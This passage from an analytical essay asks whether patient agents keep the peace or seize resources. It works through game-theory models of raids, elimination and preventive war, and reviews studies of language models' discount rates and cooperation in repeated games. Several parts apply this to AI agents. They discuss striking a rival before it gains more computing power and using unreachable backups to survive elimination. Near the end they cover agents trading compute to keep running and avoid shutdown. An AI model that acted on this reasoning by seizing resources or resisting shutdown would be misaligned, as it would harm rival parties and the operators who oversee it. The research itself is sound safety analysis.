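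The increase from 63 to 66 per cent was not statistically significant, although the expected gain from fighting rose from 15 to 75 points. Only the session that began with single-round matches and moved to longer ones showed a clear increase, from 51 to 73 per cent. McBride and Skaperdas suggest that students may have differed in their willingness to take risks. Of the 72 students, 39 fought more often at both of the higher continuation probabilities than in single-round matches, five never fought and three always did. Afterwards, 52 students said they were more likely to fight when the match was more likely to continue, and could explain why. Two-thirds of them had behaved as predicted, compared with a fifth of the others.

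The experiment is good evidence that people will gamble on lasting control when the expected payoff is higher. It is weaker evidence that patience leads to war in general, because its rules fixed most of the points on which the two sides of the theoretical dispute disagree. Students could not disarm, a loser could not return, and nobody else could intervene. As in the experiments on cooperation, the researchers varied the chance of another round and did not measure how patient the students were.

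In *The Costs of Conflict*, Smith, Houser and colleagues changed the assumption about destruction. They had 108 George Mason University students buy up to five units of arms each, then choose whether to share 100 points a round or fight for them. The chance of another round was always 75 per cent. For some students, a fight permanently removed 10 points from the prize, however many arms they had bought. For others, it removed 10 points for each unit of arms that either side had bought.

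When arms cost 10 points per unit, students chose to fight 72 per cent of the time if the damage was fixed and 38 per cent of the time if it depended on their arms. When arms cost 30 points per unit, the corresponding figures were 69 and 55 per cent. Expensive arms encouraged fighting when the damage depended on arms because students bought fewer weapons, which made fighting less damaging, and because they stood to save more by ending an armed peace.

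These results don't test patience, since the chance of another round never changed. But the permanent damage in this experiment alters the role that patience plays. In the model of McBride and Skaperdas, output recovers fully in the period after a fight. If the damage instead recurs in every period, the two sides gain from war only if

Aδ > D,

where D is now the loss per period. When a unit of arms costs 10 points a round and also destroys 10, A and D are equal, so peace is better at every discount factor below 1. A patient agent would give full weight to the damage as well as to the savings on arms. Decisive raids are therefore most attractive when the prize survives intact or is easy to rebuild.

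### Waiting for a chance to eliminate a rival

A defender of the folk theorem could object that McBride and Skaperdas get war by ignoring strategies that reward good conduct. *The Elusive Quest for Disarmed Peace* (Caro-Burnett, Galiani and Torrens, 2023) allows such strategies and assumes that diplomacy never fails, so two countries always reach the best outcome they can sustain. If neither can eliminate the other, patience supports peace, as the folk theorem suggests. Even when fighting destroys nothing, the countries can live in peace without arms once their discount factor reaches two-thirds.

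Caro-Burnett and colleagues then add a period, starting at a random time, when the winner of a fight can pay a fixed cost to eliminate the loser for good. Both countries know about this period before they decide how much to arm.

Suppose there are 20 units to divide each period, so that unarmed peace gives each country 10. In this model, a country with even a few weapons is certain to defeat an unarmed one. A fight destroys half of that period's 20 units, and eliminating the loser costs 50. The attacker therefore has a net loss of 40 units in the first period, but then gets 20 a period instead of 10. Attacking is better than peace for a country with a discount factor above 0.83. If elimination cost ten times as much, the threshold would be 0.98.

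The countries can try to prevent such an attack by arming when the opening arrives, so that an attacker would need more weapons and could still lose. In some cases this works, so a sudden arms build-up may be a way to keep the peace rather than a sign of coming war. But Caro-Burnett and colleagues prove that it can't work for countries whose discount factors are close enough to 1. These countries can cooperate until the first opening, but then they arm heavily and fight, and the survivor never needs arms again. As the discount factor approaches 1, each country's average payoff falls to half of what lasting unarmed peace would give, because they spend the rest on arms for that one war.

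This argument is the strongest reply to the folk theorem, because it allows the theorem's strategies and assumes perfect diplomacy between the two sides. It also means that a record of good behaviour may reveal little. Patient agents could respect each other's holdings for a long time because no opportunity to seize them had arisen, and an observer would see the same peace that a trigger strategy produces.

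### Attacking before a rival overtakes

So far the adversaries' relative strength has stayed constant. An agent that expects a rival to overtake it has a further reason to attack early. Political scientists call such an attack preventive war. The rising side would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing would make it keep that promise once it is stronger. James Fearon explained this problem in 1995, and Robert Powell developed the explanation in 2006.

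Suppose two agents compete for 20 units a period. Today the first has a 70 per cent chance of winning a decisive fight, but from the next period on it will have only 30 per cent. Attacking costs it 5 units once. If it waits, it can expect to bargain for 30 per cent of the output, or 6 units a period. Even if the rival hands over all 20 units today, the two options are worth

attack: 14/(1 − δ) − 5

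wait: 20 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Attacking is better than waiting at discount factors above 0.58. An agent with a factor of 0.3 values attacking at 15 and waiting at 22.6, so it takes today's 20 units and accepts its decline. An agent with a factor of 0.9 values attacking at 135 and waiting at 74. It attacks because it cares about the long period in which it would be weak if it waited.

The rival could still prevent the war if it could pay more at once. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would have to hand over another 61 units today, more than three periods' output. It would gain by borrowing that amount, if a lender trusted it to repay. McBride and Skaperdas point out that this kind of war depends on a limit to what one side can pay the other in a single period. In their own model, war can occur without that limit or a change in relative strength, because it saves the two sides, taken together, the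 cost of arming. In a 2011 laboratory test of the idea of declining power, Dustin Tingley also found that a longer future led to more conflict.

Agents that would otherwise prefer peace may have reason to attack preventively. The declining agent in the example would have no reason to attack if it could keep its current strength, because it could bargain for 14 units a period without the losses of a fight. An agent that expects its rival to receive much more computing power next month may have a similar reason to attack, but only if it can strike decisively before then.

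### Whether anyone can punish the raider

The folk theorem assumes that the players face the same game in each round, whatever happened before. A victim can therefore always retaliate, and a patient raider has more to lose than an impatient one. The models in which patience leads to war assume that victory changes the later game. In the most extreme versions, one fight ends the loser's power for good. McBride and Skaperdas also assume that nobody can enforce disarmament and that the damage from fighting is temporary. Caro-Burnett and colleagues do not need the assumption about disarmament, but their result requires that the loser be permanently eliminated.

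The effect of permanence is clearest when the loser can recover. This version of the decisive raid raises the striker's chance of success to 80 per cent, so that even fairly impatient agents find the raid attractive. After each period, the defeated agent has a 10 per cent chance of recovering. If it does, the two raid each other for ever and get 6 units each, as in the raid game. The table shows the strike's value as a weighted average per period, compared with 10 for peace.

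| Discount factor | Loser never recovers | Loser may recover |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 9.8 |
| 0.5 | 11.9 | 11.0 |
| 0.8 | 13.4 | 10.7 |
| 0.95 | 14.2 | 7.9 |

If the loser never recovers, a strike is worth more to more patient agents. If the loser may recover, the raider's extra income lasts ten periods on average, but the hostility that follows the loser's return is permanent. Only agents with discount factors between about 0.16 and 0.86 would then strike. Less patient agents don't value the later income enough to accept the initial loss, and more patient agents are deterred by the lasting hostility.

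In the original example, where the strike succeeds only 60 per cent of the time, even a 1 per cent chance of recovery each period would make the strike unprofitable at every discount factor. Caro-Burnett and colleagues also find that very patient countries can again sustain lasting cooperation when elimination is temporary, although they may still need some arms to do so. An agent with working copies or backups that a raider can't reach would be hard to eliminate permanently, but one that ran on a single machine might be unable to recover if that machine were seized.

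Third parties can punish a raider even if the victim never recovers. In the original example, a successful raider gets 18 units a period. If other agents refused to trade with it and it lost more than 1.33 units a period as a result, the strike would bring in less than peace on average, and no amount of patience would make it worthwhile. The other agents would need to know who had attacked and have a reason to give up their own trade with the raider. If the raider could then eliminate them one at a time, they would also need to act before it became too strong.

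McBride and Skaperdas also expect adversaries that value the future highly to have more reason to pay for courts and other institutions that can enforce long-term agreements. Such institutions take time to build, so patient agents could still fight a decisive war before any were in place.

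## What language models choose between sooner and later rewards

Both sides of the argument about seizure depend on how much weight agents give to later payoffs. The experiments on people did not measure patience directly, but researchers have tried to do so in language models, usually by offering a choice between some money soon and more money later. The discount rates they find range from about 4 per cent a year to well over 100 per cent, depending on the model, the wording of the question and the role the model is playing.

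### From a choice to a discount rate

Suppose a model prefers $100 now to $104 in a year, but would rather have $106 in a year than $100 now. Somewhere between those amounts, say at $105, it is indifferent. If X is the later amount that it values equally with $100 now, and T is the delay in years, its discount rate is

ρ = ln(X/100) / T.

For $105 in a year, this gives a rate of 4.9 per cent a year. The rate would be 59 per cent a year if the model required the same $105 after only a month, and 1 per cent if it accepted $105 after five years.

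A language model may answer the same question differently on different tries, and it may tend to pick whichever option is listed first. Researchers therefore repeat each question, often swap the order of the options, and estimate the discount rate that best fits all the answers.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In an early test, *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (Goli and Singh, 2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answer as survey participants. Each question offered a choice between 1,000 tokens in a month and a larger number one month to three years after that. The interest for waiting ranged from 5 to 200 per cent a year. At 100 per cent, for example, the model could have 1,000 tokens in a month or 2,000 a year later. Sometimes a model replied that it was an AI and had no preferences. To prevent this, the researchers inserted an agreement to take part before each question.

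GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 22 per cent of the time, and the interest rate made almost no difference. When both rewards came at the same time, their size did affect its choice. It seems to have compared the dates first, and the amounts only when the dates were equal. No fixed discount rate can describe these choices, because an agent with such a rate would wait if the later reward were large enough.

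GPT-4 waited more often when the interest was higher, but it took the later reward only 16 per cent of the time. Its estimated discount rate was roughly 170 to 220 per cent a year in the textbook form, or 100 to 117 per cent in the exponential form used here. Either way, a token a year away was worth about a third of a token now. When the rewards were in US dollars, its textbook rate was 119 per cent, compared with 4 to 30 per cent in earlier studies of people. When asked to reason before choosing, GPT-4 took the later reward 34.5 per cent of the time, and its textbook rate fell to about 120 to 150 per cent.

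The language of the question also affected the choices. When it answered without reasoning first, GPT-4 chose the later reward 29 per cent of the time in Malay and 5 per cent of the time in Russian. Both models were more patient on average in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose speakers can describe the future in the present tense. Earlier research found that speakers of these languages save and plan more. A model's own time preference should not change with the language of the question, so this suggests that the models were partly imitating the people who wrote their training text.

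### Sixteen newer models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest test, which covered 16 models, the newest released in November 2025. Each model chose between $100 now and a larger sum in one month, six months, one year or five years. It chose on behalf of a user it had no information about and had to explain its choice. The test put 240 different offers to each model, repeating each offer 20 times.

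They then searched for the yearly rate that best matched each model's choices. An agent that followed a fixed rate would refuse every offer below some amount and accept every offer above it. The reliability score is 1 minus the average gap between this pattern and the model's choices. If a model chose each option half the time at two of the 20 one-year offers and matched the pattern at the rest, its score for that delay would be 0.95. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5, so a score of 0.75 is about halfway between random choice and perfect consistency.

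Fourteen of the sixteen models had rates between 3.8 and 7.5 per cent a year, with GPT-5 mini the lowest. The other two were Gemini 3 Pro Preview, at 11.3 per cent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 11.4 per cent. Reliability was at least 0.80 for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 0.75, and tended to be higher in newer models. Newer Google models were not consistently more patient, since Gemini 3 Pro Preview's rate was about twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

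A low reliability score could mean that a model has no settled preference, or that it can't do the arithmetic. To find out which, Fish and colleagues told the models what interest rate the user wanted them to apply, then offered amounts close to the point of indifference. At 5 per cent, for example, $105.13 in a year is worth the same as $100 now, so a competent model should refuse $104 and $105 and accept $106 and $107. The 15 models given this test answered correctly 94 to 100 per cent of the time, so poor arithmetic explains little of the inconsistency.

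The rates for different delays show more variation than the overall scores.

| Model | 1 month | 6 months | 1 year | 5 years | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.8% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 5.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 24.8% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 9.0% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 6.0% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 3.1% | 4.1% | 3.7% | 4.7% | 3.9% |
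| GPT-5 | 5.4% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.9% | 4.9% |

Fourteen of the sixteen models had a higher yearly discount rate for a one-month delay than for a one-year delay, as hyperbolic discounting predicts. Other researchers found more direct signs of a hyperbolic curve. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and an amount from $500 to $30,000 after one to sixty months, and looked for the amount at which each model was indifferent. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic curve closely and an exponential one poorly. The hyperbolic fit improved as model scale increased, though the main analysis left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

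The EconEvals results only partly fit that account. Under hyperbolic discounting, the yearly rate should keep falling as the delay grows, but in 12 of the 16 models it was higher over five years than over one. Fish and colleagues suggest that the high one-month rates could instead reflect the trouble of waiting for a payment. If that trouble were worth 50 cents whatever the delay, a model with a true rate of 5 per cent would seem to have a rate of 11 per cent over a month, 5.5 per cent over a year and 5.1 per cent over five years. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave similar reasons the one time in twenty that it chose $100 now over $105 in a month. It said the payer might default or the user might forget to claim the money, and judged that the extra $5 was not worth the bother.

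A model with a hyperbolic discount curve can still be impatient. The hyperbolic discounter in the earlier example, with a steepness of 0.2 a day, weights a reward a year away at only 0.014, compared with 0.95 for an exponential discounter with a rate of 5 per cent a year.

### Why the early and later results differ

Newer models may be more patient, but the tests also differed in ways that could change the answers. In 2023, the models answered as survey participants, mostly without explaining themselves. In EconEvals, the newer models chose on behalf of a user and gave their reasons. A model that imitates a survey participant may reproduce people's impatience, while one that chooses for a user may apply what it has learned about sensible financial planning.

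Reasoning before the choice explains some of the gap. It made GPT-4 noticeably more patient in 2023, but its rate was still far above those in EconEvals. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) compared models with and without reasoning before the answer. The models that reasoned broke the basic rules of consistent choice less often, and when choosing between a sure sum and a gamble, they usually took the one with the higher average payoff. If a model treats a question about waiting as a similar calculation, it will probably compare the offer with an ordinary interest rate and wait if the offer is better.

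The sooner reward was available immediately in EconEvals but a month away in the 2023 test. Because immediate rewards can have extra appeal, this difference should have made the models in EconEvals less willing to wait, yet they were much more willing. No model took both tests, so the results don't show how much of the change came from the models and how much from the questions.

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave twelve older models questions that psychologists had used to document human biases. Larger and newer models answered more rationally on questions about beliefs, such as estimating probabilities, but more like people on questions about preferences, most of which involved gambles. Claude 3 Opus gave typically human answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for its predecessor, Claude 2. The researchers suggest that training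 on human feedback may be responsible. One therefore could not have predicted the low discount rates in EconEvals from capability alone.

Comparisons with people also depend on the questionnaire. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a set of 27 choices that psychologists often give to people. The answers are used to estimate how steeply someone discounts later rewards along a hyperbolic curve. People in the comparison group had a discount rate of about 0.013 a day, so $100 in thirty days was worth $72 to them. The models discounted three to eight times less steeply, which makes the same $100 worth about $89 to $95.

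These models were more patient than people, whereas GPT-4 had been less patient in 2023. Even so, valuing $100 in a month at $95 now implies a yearly discount rate of more than 50 per cent, about twice the highest rate for a one-month delay in EconEvals. Asking for step-by-step reasoning had no consistent effect. It made a model with 4 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) favour immediate rewards more, and one with 8 billion favour them less.

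### Changing the answer with a prompt

A model with a time preference of its own should keep it when irrelevant details of the question change. Fish and colleagues gave the user one of 36 names and repeated the test on six models. Differences between models accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in the measured rates, and the name accounted for almost none. The differences between models are therefore more than random noise, but changing the name is a mild test because it gives a model little reason to choose differently.

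Telling a model what outlook or identity to adopt is a stronger test. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models a list of eight choices between small sums, such as 19 cents now or 20 cents in four weeks, and asked each model to name the first choice at which it would wait. Some prompts told the model to be future-oriented or present-oriented, and others gave it a role, such as a woman, a finance minister or a person living in Iran.

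The list could yield discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so the two instructions about outlook could change a model's discount factor by at most 0.33. Only DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini showed a change close to that maximum. Grok-3 and Gemma gave the same answer every time, whatever the prompt. Llama 3 8B gave scattered answers to identical questions. GPT-4o's answers were also scattered, and it discounted the future more steeply when told to focus on the future.

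GPT-4o can adopt another discount rate. The same version of the model scored 98 per cent in EconEvals when the prompt stated the user's exact interest rate and let the model reason in its answer. Mazyaki and colleagues, by contrast, gave a vague instruction and allowed only a number in reply. The two models that followed that instruction were both built to reason before answering.

DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3-mini were also more willing to wait when playing finance ministers and less willing during a national disaster. Neither changed its answers based on where its character lived. Both were future-oriented when told to act as an AI, which Mazyaki and colleagues take as a sign that these models see themselves that way. However, "AI" was one of several assigned roles, and a model could play it by drawing on what people have written about patient, calculating machines.

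The test is also too coarse to compare models that are fairly patient. If the delay is four weeks, as in the example above, the highest possible factor of 0.95 corresponds to a discount rate of 67 per cent a year. A model with a rate of 5 per cent would give the same answer as one with a rate of 50 per cent.

The competency test in EconEvals is stronger evidence that models adopt their users' time preferences. A single sentence replaced the rate a model would otherwise have used, and the model then applied the new rate almost without error at every level from 1 to 20 per cent. The measured rate of 4 or 5 per cent is best understood as a default for users who haven't said how patient they are.

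### Choices that fit no discount rate

Some models choose in ways that no time preference can explain. Tak and colleagues offered Qwen3-4B, a small open model, sooner and later payments with many delays and premiums. The model wanted less extra money for longer waits. For example, an agent might require $110 to give up $100 today if the payment comes in a month, but only $105 if it comes in a year. Together, these answers imply that the agent values a dollar more if it arrives in a year (95 cents today) than if it arrives in a month (91 cents). The larger Qwen3-8B wanted more for longer waits, as expected, though it discounted only weakly over short ones.

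*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a US Federal Reserve working paper, infers a model's patience from a series of decisions about work. The model plays an unemployed worker who receives a benefit and one job offer each day. If it accepts an offer, it earns that wage for life. The worker also has a small chance of dying each day. A patient worker turns down low offers because a better one would pay more for many years, so the lowest wage the model accepts reveals its discount factor.

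Suppose the benefit is $100 a day, every offer is either $150 or $250 with equal probability, and the worker never dies. Turning down $150 costs $50 today and gives an even chance of earning an extra $100 a day from tomorrow. The two are equal if

50 = 0.5 × 100 × δ/(1 − δ),

which gives a daily discount factor of 0.5. A worker with a higher factor waits for the $250. Someone who accepted $150 would therefore have a discount rate of over 25,000 per cent a year.

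Cook and colleagues tested open models with up to 27 billion parameters and found average discount factors between about 0.2 and 0.8. Since each period is a day, even 0.8 corresponds to a discount rate of more than 8,000 per cent a year. Estimates for the same model and prompt varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.2 to 0.3 in nearly every case. The smallest model accepted almost any job offer, and nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit they were receiving.

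The paper treats these factors as measures of patience, and suggests that models may have learned to act quickly because users like quick answers. A simpler explanation is that the models made mistakes. Their instructions were to maximise lifetime income, which requires giving tomorrow's wages the same weight as today's, adjusted only for the chance of dying. Finding the right threshold takes some calculation, and a model that set it too low by mistake would look extremely impatient. An error could also explain why a model accepts a wage below its benefit, which even extreme impatience cannot explain.

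The wording of the job problem also had large effects. Mistral Small 3.1's discount factor was 0.46 higher in the job-search version than in a version about selling a financial asset, and Phi 4's was 0.38 lower, although the mathematics was the same. Some models recognised the job-search version as a well-known economics problem, and the researchers wrote the other versions partly to stop models from recalling the textbook answer. Giving the models personas made little difference.

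A model can also fail to account for a deadline. Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave 30 models a choice between an investment that pays $20,000 in six months and one that pays between $100,000 and $500,000 in ten years. With no deadline, either choice can be sensible, though an agent that discounts at less than 17 per cent a year should prefer even the smallest ten-year payment. But if the money must arrive within one to five years, only the six-month investment pays out in time, however patient the agent is.

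The researchers' main model, a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without reasoning first, chose the ten-year investment about half the time under such deadlines, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Without a deadline, it had kept the same preference when the options were swapped, so a consistent answer to a simple question about waiting doesn't guarantee that a model can plan around a date. Only leading commercial models, including the Claude family, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-5.4, chose correctly at least 95 per cent of the time. The smaller Claude models did so with a crude rule that failed when the deadline was further away.

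### Changing patience inside the model

Researchers can also alter a model's choices without changing the prompt by adjusting its activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and choosing each word. Rios-Sialer and colleagues first looked for the parts of their Qwen model that affect its choices between near and distant outcomes. Several methods pointed to the middle and later layers of the model's 36. They then found a direction in the activations that separates short-term from long-term answers, and shifted the activations along it while the model ran.

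The strongest successful steering multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, enough to raise its probability from 50 to 77 per cent. Steering in the opposite direction made short-term answers more likely. In longer pieces of writing, steering shifted the model's advice between dealing with urgent problems and laying out a strategy. Slightly stronger steering made its writing worse. Steering worked best several layers before the layer where the researchers could read the preference most accurately, so finding where a model represents time does not settle where to steer it.

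Similar methods had mixed results in the job-search problem. Cook and colleagues could move Phi 4 across a wide range of discount factors, up to about 0.85, but nothing they tried moved Gemma 3 much. They tested one direction meant to capture patience and another meant to capture risk tolerance, but could not tell which concept the models were using. The two are hard to separate in this problem because a worker who waits for a better offer risks dying before one comes.

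In *Latent Neural Coupling of Risk and Time Preferences in LLMs*, Leng and Nguyen identified a direction in several models' activations that runs from avoiding risk to seeking it. Pushing a model towards risk lowered its discount rate, making it more patient, and pushing it towards caution raised the rate. Among people, by contrast, the more cautious tend to be more patient.

One possible reason is that the models treat delayed rewards as risky, so less risk-averse models choose to wait more often. Consistent with this, GPT-4 in 2023 mentioned risk and uncertainty more often in its explanations as the delay grew. If this explanation is right, some of what these tests record as time preference is a judgement about whether the money will arrive.

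The link between risk tolerance and patience could affect whether an agent seizes property. In the earlier example of a decisive raid, an agent attacks only if it is patient and willing to accept a 40 per cent chance of losing everything. Adjusting a model to take more risks might also make it more patient, which would remove both reasons for holding back. Developers who want a patient agent that avoids gambles would have to check the two traits separately.

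### From hypothetical money to an agent's own resources

If the rates in EconEvals described agents with holdings of their own, all 16 models would count as patient. The highest rate, 11.4 per cent, corresponds to a yearly discount factor of 0.89. With one round a year, that is well above the 0.5 needed for peace in the raid game, and also above the 0.84 at which the decisive raid becomes worthwhile. Both predictions would therefore be the same for all 16 models, and the opposite for GPT-4, whose factor was about a third in 2023.

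These rates may not measure the models' own patience, because none of the experiments gave the model anything to keep. The money was hypothetical, and in EconEvals it belonged to someone else. A competent financial adviser would also use a discount rate near 5 per cent for a client who, like the borrowing agent described earlier, can save or borrow at that rate. An experiment could test whether models reason like such an adviser by stating a market interest rate in the prompt without saying what the user wants. If a model's answers followed that rate, they would be evidence of its grasp of finance but would reveal little about its patience.

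The answers also don't show a model's own time horizon, meaning whether anything after its task matters to it. A model can recommend $130 in five years over $100 now and still have no goal that outlasts the conversation, just as an adviser can plan a client's retirement without caring about it. The choices are hypothetical, and the model finishes its task before the later reward would arrive.

Choices about resources that an agent uses would be more informative. Suppose an agent has a five-day assignment and 100 hours of computing time, and any unspent hours grow by 10 per cent a day. If it waits until the last day, it will have 146 hours. Waiting would show that it can plan, but the assignment already gives it a reason to wait. The operator could then offer extra hours in exchange for some of the hours available during the assignment. The extra hours would arrive the day after the assignment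 ends, and the agent could use them as it likes. An agent whose goals end with the assignment should refuse to give up any useful hour, however many it is offered in return. An agent that discounts at 5 per cent a year and has uses for the later hours should accept even a small gain.

Continued operation is a harder reward to interpret. An agent that gives up computing time today to run for another week might be patient, or it might want to avoid shutdown. In either kind of test, the agent would have to believe the offer, and it might still choose whatever it expected a grader to approve of. An operator could reduce that problem by placing the choice inside ordinary work, where the agent has less reason to suspect a test, and by repeating it with different tasks and users to see whether the discount rate stays the same.

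## Whether language-model agents respond to the prospect of future rounds

In a repeated game, unlike in a question about money, another player can retaliate. Researchers have had language models play repeated prisoner's dilemmas, and many of the models cooperated. It is harder to establish whether they did so because of the rounds still to come.

### Changing the chance of another round

Suppose the other agent in the raid game uses grim trigger. If each round has a 90 per cent chance of leading to another, an agent that cares about its total payoff can expect 100 units from refraining and 68 from raiding, so it should refrain. If the chance is 30 per cent, it can expect 14.3 from refraining and 16.6 from raiding, so it should raid. An agent that refrains out of kindness, or that copies tit for tat out of habit, would refrain in both cases, so its behaviour would differ from the first agent's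 only at 30 per cent.

A high cooperation rate is not by itself evidence of patience. A better test is to keep the payoffs fixed, change only the continuation probability and see whether behaviour changes too. The probabilities should fall on both sides of the lowest one that can sustain cooperation, which is 0.5 in the raid game. If all of them are above it, even an agent that calculates perfectly may cooperate at the same rate throughout.

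This design could measure patience. The effective discount factor is the agent's own discount factor multiplied by the continuation probability. If an agent facing grim trigger starts to raid when the probability falls below 0.625, its own factor is 0.8 a round, because 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. But researchers usually tell the model to maximise its total score, which amounts to telling it not to discount. Their results show whether models consider the future when instructed to, but provide little evidence of how much weight the models would give it otherwise.

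### Gemini and GPT-4o-mini in shrinking games

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma among 24 players. Each tournament began with two copies of ten hand-written strategies, including tit for tat and grim trigger, and two copies each of a Google model and an OpenAI model. Every player played every other, and after each of five phases the highest-scoring strategies gained copies at the expense of the rest. In each round, two cooperators got 3 points each, two defectors got 1 each, and a lone defector got 5 while its partner got nothing. With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium if the chance of another round is at least 0.5. The prompt stated the chance that the match would end.

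| Share of moves that were cooperative | 90% chance of another round | 75% chance | 25% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 63% | 47% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 77% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 80% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88% | 87% | 96% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash behaved much as the theory predicts. After a round of mutual cooperation, it cooperated again 99 per cent of the time when the chance of another round was 90 per cent, and 98 per cent of the time when the chance was 75 per cent. It never did so when the chance was 25 per cent, which is too low to sustain cooperation.

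GPT-4o-mini seems to have cooperated more as the chance of another round fell, which Payne and Alloui-Cros find puzzling. Shorter matches may explain much of the rise. With a 25 per cent chance of another round, a match lasts 1.33 rounds on average, so three-quarters of all moves are opening moves. With a 90 per cent chance, only about a tenth are. Suppose a player follows the same rule in all three tournaments: it always cooperates on the opening move, then cooperates on 85 per cent of later moves because it sometimes retaliates. As the chance of another round fell, its cooperation rate would rise from about 87 to 89 to 96 per cent, close to GPT-4o-mini's rates. GPT-4o-mini also responded to exploitation at a nearly constant rate, cooperating with a partner that had just exploited it 16, 19 and 17 per cent of the time, though the last figure rests on very few cases. The simplest reading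 is that it ignored the chance of another round.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed as some strategies spread. By the end of the shortest games, 16 of the 24 players were copies of Gemini. GPT-4o-mini had disappeared before the third phase, after just 194 moves. Gemini also defected against partners that had just cooperated with it, so hostile opponents alone can't explain its defections.

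The models explained every move, and two other models classified a sample of the explanations. In the shortest games, Gemini referred to the length of the match in 146 of 148 sampled explanations, and GPT-4o-mini in 3 of 10. In one of these, GPT-4o-mini noted the 75 per cent chance that the game would end and then cooperated to build trust. Gemini's explanations match what it did, although a model can write a plausible reason for a move it would have made anyway.

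### Repetition in CoopEval

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o and several newer models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash (with and without reasoning) and Qwen3-30B. They told each model to maximise its own points, left out the games' names and replaced the actions' names with neutral labels. In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while its partner gets nothing. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives its partner 2, so an average payoff of 1.86 means players cooperated about 86 per cent of the time.

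| Chance of another round | Average payoff | Approximate cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None (single round) | 1.10 | 10% |
| 70% | 1.86 | 86% |
| 80% | 1.77 | 77% |
| 90% | 1.84 | 84% |

Repetition made a large difference, but varying the chance of another round made almost none. This is weak evidence that the agents do not calculate, because all three probabilities exceed 50 per cent, which is again the lowest that can sustain cooperation in this game. A calculating player that doubted its partner would still have some reason to cooperate more at 90 per cent. If it thinks its partner will either use grim trigger or always defect, cooperating is worthwhile only if it puts the chance of grim trigger at 43 per cent or more when the continuation probability is 70 per cent, but 11 per cent is enough when it is 90 per cent. Calculating players that already trusted their partners would show no difference.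 A continuation probability of 30 per cent would have been much more informative, because it is too low to sustain cooperation.

The jump between a single round and a repeated game is consistent with the models calculating the value of future rounds. But from the second round on, each model also saw a record of recent moves, so it may have been responding to its partner's good behaviour rather than to the prospect of more rounds. In another version, Tewolde and colleagues changed the partners every round and showed each player its new partner's history. The chance of playing again was still 80 per cent, but the average payoff fell to about 1.4. In the simplest version of this game, the average payoff also fell as the chance of another round rose, from 1.54 at 70 per cent to 1.32 at 90 per cent, which calculation does not obviously explain.

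Results from different games with the same 80 per cent chance of another round also don't fit the theory well. For each game, the table shows the share of the possible gain from full cooperation that the models achieved, and the lowest continuation probability at which grim trigger can sustain full cooperation.

| Repeated game | Lowest probability needed | Share of possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
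| Traveller's dilemma | 0.25 | 36% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.50 | 77% |
| Public goods game with three players | 0.50 | 33% |
| Trust game | 0.63 | 89% |

In the traveller's dilemma, two players name prices and whoever names the lower one earns a bonus, so each wants to slightly undercut the other. Cooperation requires less patience in this game than in the other three, yet the models did poorly at it. They did best in the trust game, where cooperation requires the most patience. The number of players, the steps of reasoning required and other differences between the games probably matter too, but the models clearly weren't just checking whether future rounds mattered enough to meet the theoretical minimum for cooperation.

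### Random and known endings

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, repeated Dal Bó's experiment on random and known endings with six models in place of people. Some games continued after each round with a stated probability of 0, 1/2 or 3/4. Others had a known length of one, two or four rounds, matching the average lengths of the random games. Mutual cooperation paid 65 points each and mutual defection 35, while a lone defector got 100 and its partner 10. With these payoffs, the lowest continuation probability that can sustain cooperation is about 0.54, so only 3/4 is high enough.

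| Average rounds | People, stated chance | People, known length | Models, stated chance | Models, known length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% | 33% | 16% |
| 2 | 27% | 10% | 38% | 21% |
| 4 | 38% | 21% | 38% | 24% |

People cooperated four times as often when the chance of another round was 3/4 as when there was none. Over the same range, the models' average cooperation rate rose only from 33 to 38 per cent, and all of that rise came between chances of 0 and 1/2, where cooperation still could not be an equilibrium. The models cooperated more in games with a stated chance of another round than in games of known length, which might look like sensitivity to an uncertain future.

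The first row suggests otherwise. A game with no chance of a second round is the same as a game that lasts one round, and people treated the two alike. But the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt gave the chance of a second round as zero as when it said the game would last one round. Zheng and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future is enough to increase cooperation.

The models also differed widely, which the averages do not show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in every round when the chance of another round was zero, but only 37.5 per cent of the time when told there would be one round. At a chance of 3/4 it cooperated 99 per cent of the time, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated between 62 and 66 per cent of the time throughout. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek-R1 nearly always defected, even at 3/4.

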